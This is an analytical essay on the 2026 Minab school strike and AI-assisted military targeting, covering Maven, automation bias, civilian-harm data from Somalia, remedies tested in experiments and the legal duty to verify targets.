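The American case concerns a building, so identifying the target was a simpler question. The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was once inside a Revolutionary Guards compound. A satellite image from 2013 shows it there, but images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the compound and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, commercial satellite images also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

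The American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Los Angeles Times, citing mainly unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, and nobody corrected the classification.

The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained warnings that staff needed to verify old intelligence again. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update all the information before the war began.

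In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

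Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182. The most detailed, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, for a total of 156. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* reports that a UN mission cited matching figures from Minab's prosecutor. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media have published higher but inconsistent numbers. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) repeats a total of 168 dead, including 123 children, whereas The New Arab cites 168 children and 14 teachers. The 168 in the second version may be the total number of dead, misreported as the number of children.

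The Pentagon has still not published its findings. It began a full investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Members of Congress had proposed measures to force the report's release, but ABC Color reported on 27 November, more than three weeks after the elections, that the conclusions had still not been released.

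Until the report appears, outsiders can check the satellite images but not most of what the officials said about decisions inside Central Command. The officials know more than anyone else who has spoken, but they may want to draw attention to some failures and away from others.

### When no warning looks like a clearance

According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. The officials were unsure why the staff expected this. If a reviewer assumed the Minab entry was sound because there was no warning beside it, and so did not look at a recent image, the reviewer made an omission error. This would be an omission error even if Maven worked as Palantir had designed it, because the reviewer relied on an alert that the system would never have given.

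The absence of a warning is useful evidence only if the software usually warns of problems. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 entries, ten are dangerously out of date. If the software flags nine of them, only one remains among the unflagged entries, and a reviewer has some reason to worry less. If the software cannot flag outdated entries, all ten remain. A reviewer who wrongly believes it can will see nothing on the screen to correct the mistake and will underestimate the danger tenfold.

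As with the barracks that became a clinic, it also matters whether the reviewer could have found the truth. At Minab, there had been images of the change for about nine years, and the school operated openly. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings revealed the school. It is not publicly known how much time any particular reviewer had.

It is also unknown whether the people who expected Maven to flag old data reviewed the school. If they worked only on other targets, their expectation reveals a dangerous habit at Central Command but did not cause this strike. A reviewer may also have made a commission error by accepting Maven's recommendation to hit the site on the first day. That recommendation was wrong only because the site had been misclassified.

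CNN's account suggests a different error, in which staff saw the target-development platform's warning about old intelligence but decided there was no time to act on it. Both accounts could be true if the people who developed the target saw the warnings but those who approved it later in Maven did not. A general notice that thousands of entries need checking is also easier to ignore than a warning that a particular building now has a playground.

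A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault in this case. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

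After the strike, Palantir added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition supports Palantir's position that it had not previously promised that Maven would do this, but also suggests that Maven could have done it. If the function works well, staff may check even less, as people tend to when a machine is reliable.

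### Old data, speed and missing staff

People, not software, made the underlying mistake. Albergotti argued in March 2026, before the officials described the investigation, that the people who compile target lists were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. The base was a deliberate target, probably from a list American staff had maintained for years. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but his sources said reviewers normally requested this only after noticing something odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested it in this case.

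His account of the old data agrees with what the officials later said, but the conclusion that humans "not AI" were to blame is too simple. He inferred much of his description of the review from usual practice, and he could not yet have known about the staff who expected Maven to flag old data. People put the error in the database, and trust in software may then have helped keep reviewers from catching it. Better image-comparison software or less trust in the existing software might have prevented the strike.

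Speed is harder to separate from reliance on Maven. Someone who has to approve hundreds of targets in a short time may defer to software without particularly trusting it. But software made the demand for 1,000 targets in a day more realistic by preparing the lists so quickly. The military could also have used some of the time it saved to check old entries. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 25 analysts four ten-hour days. Some targets would need much longer, but a quick look at a recent image of each building seems feasible for a force of that size.

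Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation units, whose staff had the job of looking for civilians, and the headcount across several teams fell by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up this work after the 2021 strike in Kabul.

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They include mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating how many civilians are present and developing less dangerous ways to strike. It is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this site. The school was not hidden, and someone mapping civilian buildings would have been looking for places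 like it. But a team of ten might still have missed it among more than 1,000 targets, especially if its members had started with the same database.

Over-reliance on Maven may well have contributed to the school's misidentification, but it is a weaker explanation than the neglected database. A correct database entry alone would almost certainly have kept the school safe, since military experts told Albergotti that a known school would have come off the list. More time or more civilian-harm staff would have made it safer only if someone had used them to check that particular building. If staff had known that Maven did not check for old data, they would still have needed the time and the instruction to check it themselves.

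### Did civilian deaths rise when Maven reached Somalia?

Civilian deaths from alleged American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven's reported arrival there, according to Airwars data, but Maven may not have been the cause. In November 2026, Airwars published a comparison of the strikes before and after December 2017, when the journalist Katrina Manson says Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts. The last row of the table is calculated from them.

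| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike.

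The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may even be due to chance. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. By a rough calculation that treats each strike as independent, a difference this large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance.

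The rules for strikes had also changed nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI.

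The two-year comparison is also hard to interpret because the "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. Comparing those nine months with the first months of Maven, when the rules were similar, would be more informative. Even then, nobody outside the military could tell which strikes had involved the software, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi acknowledges that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

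The figures also don't separate misidentified civilians from bystanders near a real target. Software that found more real fighters could lead to more bystander deaths without misidentifying anyone.

The analysis is stronger evidence against the claim that early Maven made strikes safer. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm in Somalia. A large protective effect would probably be visible unless the looser rules had cancelled it out, but a small effect in either direction could easily be hidden.

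Early versions of the software were often unreliable in unfamiliar places. Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. The models may have been more accurate in Somalia, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the higher-profile wars. If commanders thought that mistakes there mattered less, they may have had less reason to check how often the software was wrong.

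Accurate detection can also lead to misidentification. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, people misidentified the men in a vehicle they might not have seen without Maven.

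### Options that never reach a reviewer

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the usual worry about automation bias concerns too late a stage in the process, because software can cause harm before anyone reviews a recommendation by determining which options a commander sees. He defines automation bias as giving too much weight to the machine's recommended target when the commander can see several plausible ones. In the "triage trap", the screen shows only one target, which the commander can approve but has nothing to compare with.

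He describes a training exercise in which an AI system watched hotel cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping his head down. The system did not recognise him, so it gave that camera a low priority and showed the analysts more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left the building and someone rewound the video. Until then, no analyst had misjudged the man, because the system had not shown him to them.

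The distinction is useful, but it overlaps with omission errors. The analysts relied too much on the system if they could easily have watched the side exit and didn't because the system hadn't flagged it, but not if the system gave them no practical way to watch it. At Minab, a reviewer who could open recent images in a few clicks was in the first position, and one who saw only a name, a category and coordinates was closer to the second.

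Software endangers civilians more when it hides evidence that a proposed target may be civilian than when it hides other possible targets. If the commander never sees the fence beside the school, or the doubts of the analyst who noticed it, the commander can't weigh them. Hiding other possible targets may make a strike less effective, but it doesn't turn a civilian into a target. A list like Lavender's has to leave most people out, which protects the civilians among them.

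People also left out evidence before this software existed, as staff did when they recorded "exclusive use" of the building in Tabqa. Software can repeat such an omission across a thousand targets in minutes. It could also display the age of each report and any conflicting evidence beside the target, so using software doesn't make the problem inevitable.

Talbert supports his argument with an anecdote and the contested reports about Lavender, which don't show how often the triage trap occurs. He contrasts the trap with the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, in which he thinks crews could see the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. However, the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little contrary evidence. If Talbert is right, asking reviewers to be more sceptical will help less than expected, because they will still need something to check the recommendation against. *AI military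 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

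## Does a human check remove the errors, and what makes it work better?

A human check can remove most of a machine's errors or none of them, depending largely on whether the reviewer has evidence that the machine did not use.

In an invented example, a city has 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters. Software examines all of them and flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 1,800 men, but only 2 percent of the 98,000 civilians, or 1,960 men. The table shows who remains on the list after different kinds of review.

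| Review | Civilians left | Fighters left | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,960 | 1,800 | 52% |
| Careful: rejects 80% of the civilians and 10% of the fighters | 392 | 1,620 | 19% |
| Hurried: rejects 20% of the civilians and 3% of the fighters | 1,568 | 1,746 | 47% |
| Confirms only that each person is an adult man | 1,960 | 1,800 | 52% |

The careful reviewer removes 1,568 civilians and 180 fighters from the list, but almost one in five of the remaining names still belongs to a civilian. The reviewer in the last row checks whether each target is a man. The software examined only men, so even a careful reviewer who makes no mistakes cannot use this check to tell the civilians on the list from the fighters.

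Checking the traits the software used has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Suppose the software flags men who visited a certain building and often changed phones. A reviewer who sees in a man's file that he did visit the building confirms that the software read its data correctly, but learns nothing new about whether he is a fighter. The 1,960 civilians are on the list because they resemble fighters in these ways. Someone who could correctly classify 95 percent of men chosen at random might do much worse with these civilians.

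Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. A second careful reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the number of civilians approved as targets from 392 to 78, but would also wrongly reject another 162 fighters. A second reviewer who read the same file with the same assumptions would approve most of the same 392 civilians. Even with separate evidence, reviewers who share assumptions can make the same mistake, as two analysts watching different drone feeds will if both believe that men who gather before dawn are fighters.

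CNA reached a similar conclusion from real operations. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, some participants wanted to require that a person make the final decision to fire. CNA replied that people had made that decision in Kunar and Uruzgan and had still killed civilians. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security", and that people can make a good system worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they would.

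A launch computer can measure nearly everything it needs, but targeting software has no sensor that detects whether a man is a fighter. The case for human review is therefore stronger in targeting, provided that the reviewer can find out something the software could not.

### How realistic the tests are

Several remedies might make hurried reviewers more careful. Researchers have tested some only on students, and militaries have used others in war without a proper comparison.

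| Remedy | Most realistic evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with a machine that fails | Laboratory, with students | Training time and more checking afterwards |
| Lessons about automation bias | Laboratory, with students | A short lesson |
| Training to withhold fire | Live-fire exercises, with police | Several hours per person |
| Showing findings instead of commands | Flight simulator, with pilots | Users must reach their own conclusion |
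| Explanations | Experiments on advice | Reading time and possible misplaced trust |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Indirect, from laboratory experiments | A full review of every case |
| Accountability | Laboratory and flight simulator, with mixed results | Time spent checking and recording |
| An appointed dissenter, or a delay | Inference from past strikes | Staff time and some lost targets |
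| Moving decisions earlier | Operations in Afghanistan | Planning and surveillance |
| Software that warns of civilians | Field experiments, for protected symbols only | False alerts and trust in silence |

None of the laboratory tests used staff whose job is to choose targets.

### Practice with a machine that fails

People who have seen a machine fail check it more than people who have only heard that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a part broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

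The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of them. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

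When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the rates were 22 and 18 percent. The unpractised students had learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from the training, but in a strike cell that first failure could kill a family.

At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students carried out the repair it recommended. The practice made no difference to this error. It had taught students to keep watching the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to question the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at the same laboratory that had the opposite result. Students who had seen false diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

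Trainers therefore need to include both kinds of failure. An exercise for targeting staff might contain a farmer's pipes that the software labels a rocket launcher and a clinic that it fails to mark.

Most of the students who made the wrong repair had not opened all the readings they needed, but a fifth of them had opened every one and still followed the advice, so easier access to evidence would not have helped them. The experiment was small, with about a dozen students in each group, and the test came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. Students who had seen the aid miss faults also did extra work, opening about a third more readings per minute while nothing was wrong.

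Teaching people about automation bias can reduce these errors. In the experiment that compared single students with pairs, Skitka also varied what the students were told beforehand. Those told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

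The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third, but the students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions and made as many omission errors as the other students. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction had no effect. A commander who orders staff to check everything and adds a reminder to the display would be relying on the two measures that failed in this experiment. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

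Drivers also ignore reminders. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who kept ignoring them. The American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later, and Kahn and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether the changes worked.

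Recent results leave the value of training uncertain, because neither the West Point experiment nor the trial of doctors who consulted ChatGPT assigned training at random.

### Training to withhold fire

Some shooting errors happen because people cannot stop an action they have already begun. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that participants who shot more simulated civilians were worse at holding back a response once it had started, but did not have a general "itchy trigger finger".

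The researchers then gave some participants three one-hour sessions on two tasks that exercised this ability, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?*. These people tended to shoot fewer civilians afterwards. The Association's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that others practised visual search and did not improve, so the benefit probably did not come from simply expecting to do better. In the simulation, the trained participants also hit more of the right targets, according to theGIST's *The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (2015).

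Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, moved the test to a firing range, where police officers shot live ammunition from their own service weapons before and after cognitive training. The researchers report that safety improved significantly. Biggs was a co-author, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) found no such benefit in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*. They registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned 73 students to two versions of an online exercise. Both versions involved searching groups of pictures for a person with a weapon, but only one included a distracting item that students had to ignore. Forty-nine students completed enough of the six half-hour sessions for the main analysis. The training helped with a standard test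 of ignoring distractions, but not with a task in which students pressed a key when a person on the screen had a gun. The exercise differed from the one Biggs and colleagues used, so the result doesn't refute theirs, but it suggests that not every exercise in self-control makes people safer with a gun.

More realistic police and military training has shown some promise. In the live exercise with role players described in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, seven of 24 participants shot an unarmed person before training and none did afterwards. But there was no control group, and people may do better the second time because they know what kind of test to expect. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets who learned where to look and how to direct their attention made better decisions in live-fire video scenarios than a control group given traditional firearms training.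 A preregistered replication, *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024), found that this kind of training improved how cadets carried out their response, but both groups already made so few errors that there was little room for improvement.

These exercises could help a soldier at a checkpoint, who has a second or two to stop himself from firing. They would help a strike cell much less, because its errors can come from mistaken beliefs rather than reflexes. The analysts who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul came to believe over eight hours that he was a bomber. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2008) argued that training should counter false expectations directly, but it proposed a research agenda rather than a tested course.

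### What the screen should show

A machine's errors do less damage when the machine reports what it has detected and leaves the decision to the user. Sarter and Schroeder tested this in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do.

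Both the status and command displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially when they used the command display or faced unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays for dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated targeting task.

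A status display for a proposed strike might show that two men loaded heavy containers into a car, that nobody has read its number plate, and that the newest image of the house is eight years old. A command display would show "strike". But labels such as "military-aged male" or "headquarters" in a status display could mislead a reviewer about as much as a recommendation would.

Showing reviewers how reliable the machine is can also help, as it did for participants who learned how often Wang and colleagues' identification device was right. In the invented city, the software is 98 percent accurate, but showing that figure beside a name would mislead the reviewer, because only 48 percent of the men it flags are fighters. A reviewer needs to know the share of flagged men in that district who turned out to be fighters.

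In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios with an identification system that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the system's reliability and how clearly the soldiers could see through their goggles significantly affected the results.

Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes research in which people said they relied more on an AI agent's advice when it was easier to explain, but they didn't actually rely on it more. A commander therefore can't judge an explanation by asking staff whether it helped, and has to compare their decisions with and without it. Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations can also strengthen misplaced trust. The university suggests that letting people choose how much explanation they receive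 may improve accuracy more than giving everyone more of it.

It also matters whether the explanation contains anything a reviewer can check. If it cites "six calls to members of the opposing army", an analyst can ask who those people are and whether the man runs the shop where they buy bread, whereas "strong resemblance to known fighters" gives the analyst nothing to check.

### Answering before seeing the advice

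A reviewer who records an answer before seeing the machine's advice has at least formed an independent opinion, but the evidence that this protects reviewers from wrong advice is indirect. The clinicians in Goddard and colleagues' reviews had already reached a decision when they saw the advice, and wrong advice seemed to mislead them less than it misled radiologists who saw a suggestion along with each mammogram. However, the tasks and the ways of counting errors were different.

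Answering before the machine does is not enough when a person's own evidence is weak. Holbrook's participants also answered before the robot did, and they changed more than half of the answers it contradicted.

Targeting software creates another obstacle, because reviewers know that it flagged every name on its list. Staff could hide which men were flagged by mixing their files with those of similar men who were not. In the invented city, one extra file for each flagged man would add 3,760 files, or 188 hours of work at three minutes each. This might be worth doing for a sample, since recording reviewers' answers before they learn who was flagged would also let staff measure how often the software changes reviewers' minds and in which direction.

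### Accountability, dissent and delay

Students have made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their work. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Skitka and colleagues also reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect of accountability among professional pilots, who may already feel accountable because they are aboard the aircraft they fly.

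How well a human check works depends partly on what the army holds reviewers accountable for. Strike staff rarely learn whether they identified someone correctly, so a commander can seldom judge them by results. The commander can ask which images they opened, what evidence they sought that the target was civilian, and why they rejected that evidence. These questions take time and can become a form that everyone fills in the same way. They also need to cover both kinds of error, because reviewers blamed only for missed fighters will approve doubtful names, and those blamed only for dead civilians may reject nearly everything.

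The inquiry into the Kabul strike recommended changes to procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Said made three recommendations:

- a procedure to reduce confirmation bias
- better sharing of information within the strike cell and with the teams supporting it
- a better assessment of whether civilians are present

Said's recommendations match the failures he found. The supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat, and analysts had given weight to a computer bag because the airport bomber three days earlier had used one. But Said limited the recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities and thought they did not apply to typical counterterrorism strikes, for which staff gather information over days. That scope seems too narrow, because staff also failed to question their first assumptions about the villa in Mosul and the "headquarters"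 in Tabqa.

One option is to appoint a dissenter to argue that the target is a civilian. Dissent alone may achieve little, since neither the specialists' reports of children in Uruzgan nor the officer's warning on the *Vincennes* stopped the attack. A dissenter would need to speak directly to the person making the decision and be able to hold the strike until someone had answered a specific question, such as whether the number plate matched. The dissenter would also need other sources of information. Otherwise, the dissenter would resemble the second crew member in Skitka's experiment, who did not reduce errors.

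Delay can help for the same reason, if someone uses it to learn something new. In Kabul, another eight hours of the same video might not have changed anything, but checking the driver's name could have. With the Tornado over Kuwait, waiting alone would probably have prevented the error.

Delay lets some real targets escape or attack first. Suppose staff in the invented city hold back the 2,012 names the careful reviewer approved until they have one more independent fact about each person. If this clears 90 percent of the remaining civilians, and 5 percent of the fighters escape while staff wait, the list falls to 39 civilians and 1,539 fighters. The delay spares 353 civilians and loses 81 fighters, some of whom the army may find again. Delay is harder to justify when a bomber is reported to be on his way to a crowded airport, so staff need to ask whether the report of urgency is reliable.

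### Moving decisions earlier

The best evidence from real operations supports preparing more before anyone has to decide under pressure. The American military estimated that its attack at Bala Baluk, Afghanistan, in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the international forces soon afterwards, changed how they planned operations.

Planners began to consider what might put civilians at risk and to prepare alternatives. For instance, they placed snipers in advance to make troops less likely to need artillery or bombs. They also gave more priority to learning what normal life looked like in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake everyday activity for a threat. CNA thinks these changes worked largely because they reduced the number of decisions soldiers had to make under pressure.

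Later guidance addressed specific errors that analysts had found in the records. One rule required a strike called in to protect troops under fire to stop once the troops were safe, unless a commander approved a new attack. Another clarified that limits on bombing compounds also applied to groups of people in the open. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. Where they could measure it, harm per operation also fell, so the improvement did not come only from fewer operations.

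CNA found no apparent increase in failed missions or friendly casualties from the changes, and in some settings missions became more effective. This is plausible, since a force that attacks the wrong people has also failed to attack the enemy. But the changes required planners, surveillance aircraft and time.

The evidence is limited because there was no control group of units without the new rules, and the war changed in other ways during those years. CNA had also helped to design the changes it was evaluating. The 20 percent covers all civilian harm, so we can't tell from it how many misidentifications the changes prevented. Earlier rules, in 2005, 2007 and 2008, had failed to stop the most serious incidents, so an order to be careful is not enough.

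CNA's staff also tracked the rate of harm from month to month. In January 2011 they saw it rising for several types of operation and told headquarters, which could not have known which operations to look at without a count. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rate fell again. The new procedures may not explain the whole drop, because an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one by chance.

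The Pentagon tried to make this kind of work permanent in its civilian-harm action plan of August 2022. The plan called for systematic measures against misidentification, including assigning people to challenge the assumptions behind a target. Later cuts to civilian-harm staff removed most of the people who would have carried out the plan, so it was never fairly tested.

### Software that looks for civilians

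Software can also help by searching for evidence against a strike. Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of alert. One would warn that new people had entered the target area. Another would compare the images used for a damage estimate with recent ones and point out changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building. A third would detect that a drone was no longer following the original vehicle, and the last would recognise protected symbols such as a red cross.

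When they wrote in 2022, only the last had been tested in the field. They report that field experiments by the Australian military had shown it was useful. The others were proposals built on existing techniques.

These alerts have an advantage over software that looks for fighters, because a false alarm usually delays a strike instead of killing someone. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, and ten would hit civilians whom nobody has noticed. An alert that catches nine of the ten and goes off wrongly in 5 percent of the other cases would interrupt about 59 strikes, about 50 of them unnecessarily. Most commanders could manage 50 extra checks to avoid nine strikes on civilians. If the alert went off at every second target, though, staff would probably start to dismiss it, as officials reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

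An alert also has to be based on better information than the crew has. Software examining the same pictures would have had as much trouble as the crews did with the Kunduz hospital's symbol and the World Central Kitchen logos. A map of the charity's agreed movements would have been more useful to the people who directed the strike on its cars. A symbol also doesn't prove that a target is protected, since a site can lose its protection and fighters sometimes misuse emblems.

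Designers could make the screen show what the software has not checked, so that staff don't treat the absence of an alert as clearance. A message such as "No recent image examined" is harder to mistake for clearance than a blank space.

### Measuring the reviewers

An army that adopts any of these measures still has to find out whether its reviewers are more like the careful one in the invented city or the hurried one. The National Intelligence University recommends improving how well people and machines perform together, as well as the machine's own error rate. An army could measure this joint performance by mixing files on known civilians into the reviewers' ordinary work, with safeguards so that nobody could act on them. If reviewers reject 50 of 250 such files, they are catching 20 percent of the false flags. At three minutes per file, the test would take twelve and a half hours.

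The test files would have to resemble the software's real mistakes. If the army used files on grandmothers and toddlers, reviewers would reject nearly all of them, but the army would learn little about whether they would catch a harder error, such as a young man flagged for making six calls to suspected militants who buy bread from him.

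## What does the law ask of someone who relies on a mistaken identification?

An officer who attacks a school she mistook for a barracks may have committed no crime, even though her country has broken the law of war. A criminal court has to decide what she knew and intended, but a claim against the state can be based on its forces' failure to make a check they could have made.

### The duty to verify

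Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. If doubt remains after the checks, the presumption of civilian status still applies.

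When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Other states use similar wording. Attackers are therefore judged on what they could have found out at the time, not on what investigators learned later. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and could check very little, but planners who put a fixed building on a target list can nearly always look at a recent picture of it.

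Fast software complicates this test because an army may have created its own shortage of time. The Patriot crew had to decide before the missile they believed was approaching could arrive, but Christo's analyst had only three minutes because an order set that limit. If feasibility depended only on what the analyst could do in three minutes, an army could reduce its legal duty by shortening the deadline. Since Article 57 also applies to those who plan an attack, the better reading is that whoever sets the deadline must justify it. Sometimes they can, because a slower opening attack may give the enemy time to fire its missiles at cities. That justification is much stronger when the target is a mobile launcher than when it is a building that has stood in the same place for a decade.

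Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare every building on a target list with last month's image in a few seconds, a military that has it can hardly claim there was no time. Maven can now check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, so American planners who skip that check will have a weaker excuse than they had before the Minab strike.

The law allows officers to rely on a machine, just as it allows them to rely on a map or a colleague, but they need a good reason to trust its output for the purpose they're using it for. In the invented city, more than half of the men flagged by the software were civilians, so a flag alone would leave far too much doubt. There is no agreed percentage at which doubt becomes small enough, and states generally don't accept that the slightest doubt rules out an attack.

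The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows how the duty can be spread across many people. American aircraft hit the embassy, killing three people, because officials mistook it for a Yugoslav military procurement agency. They had used a faulty method to locate the agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. It thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. The United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage.

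### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake must also be reasonable. The classic case supporting an honesty-only test is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not pursue him as he had feared, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because he could honestly have concluded, from the facts as they appeared to him, that it was necessary.

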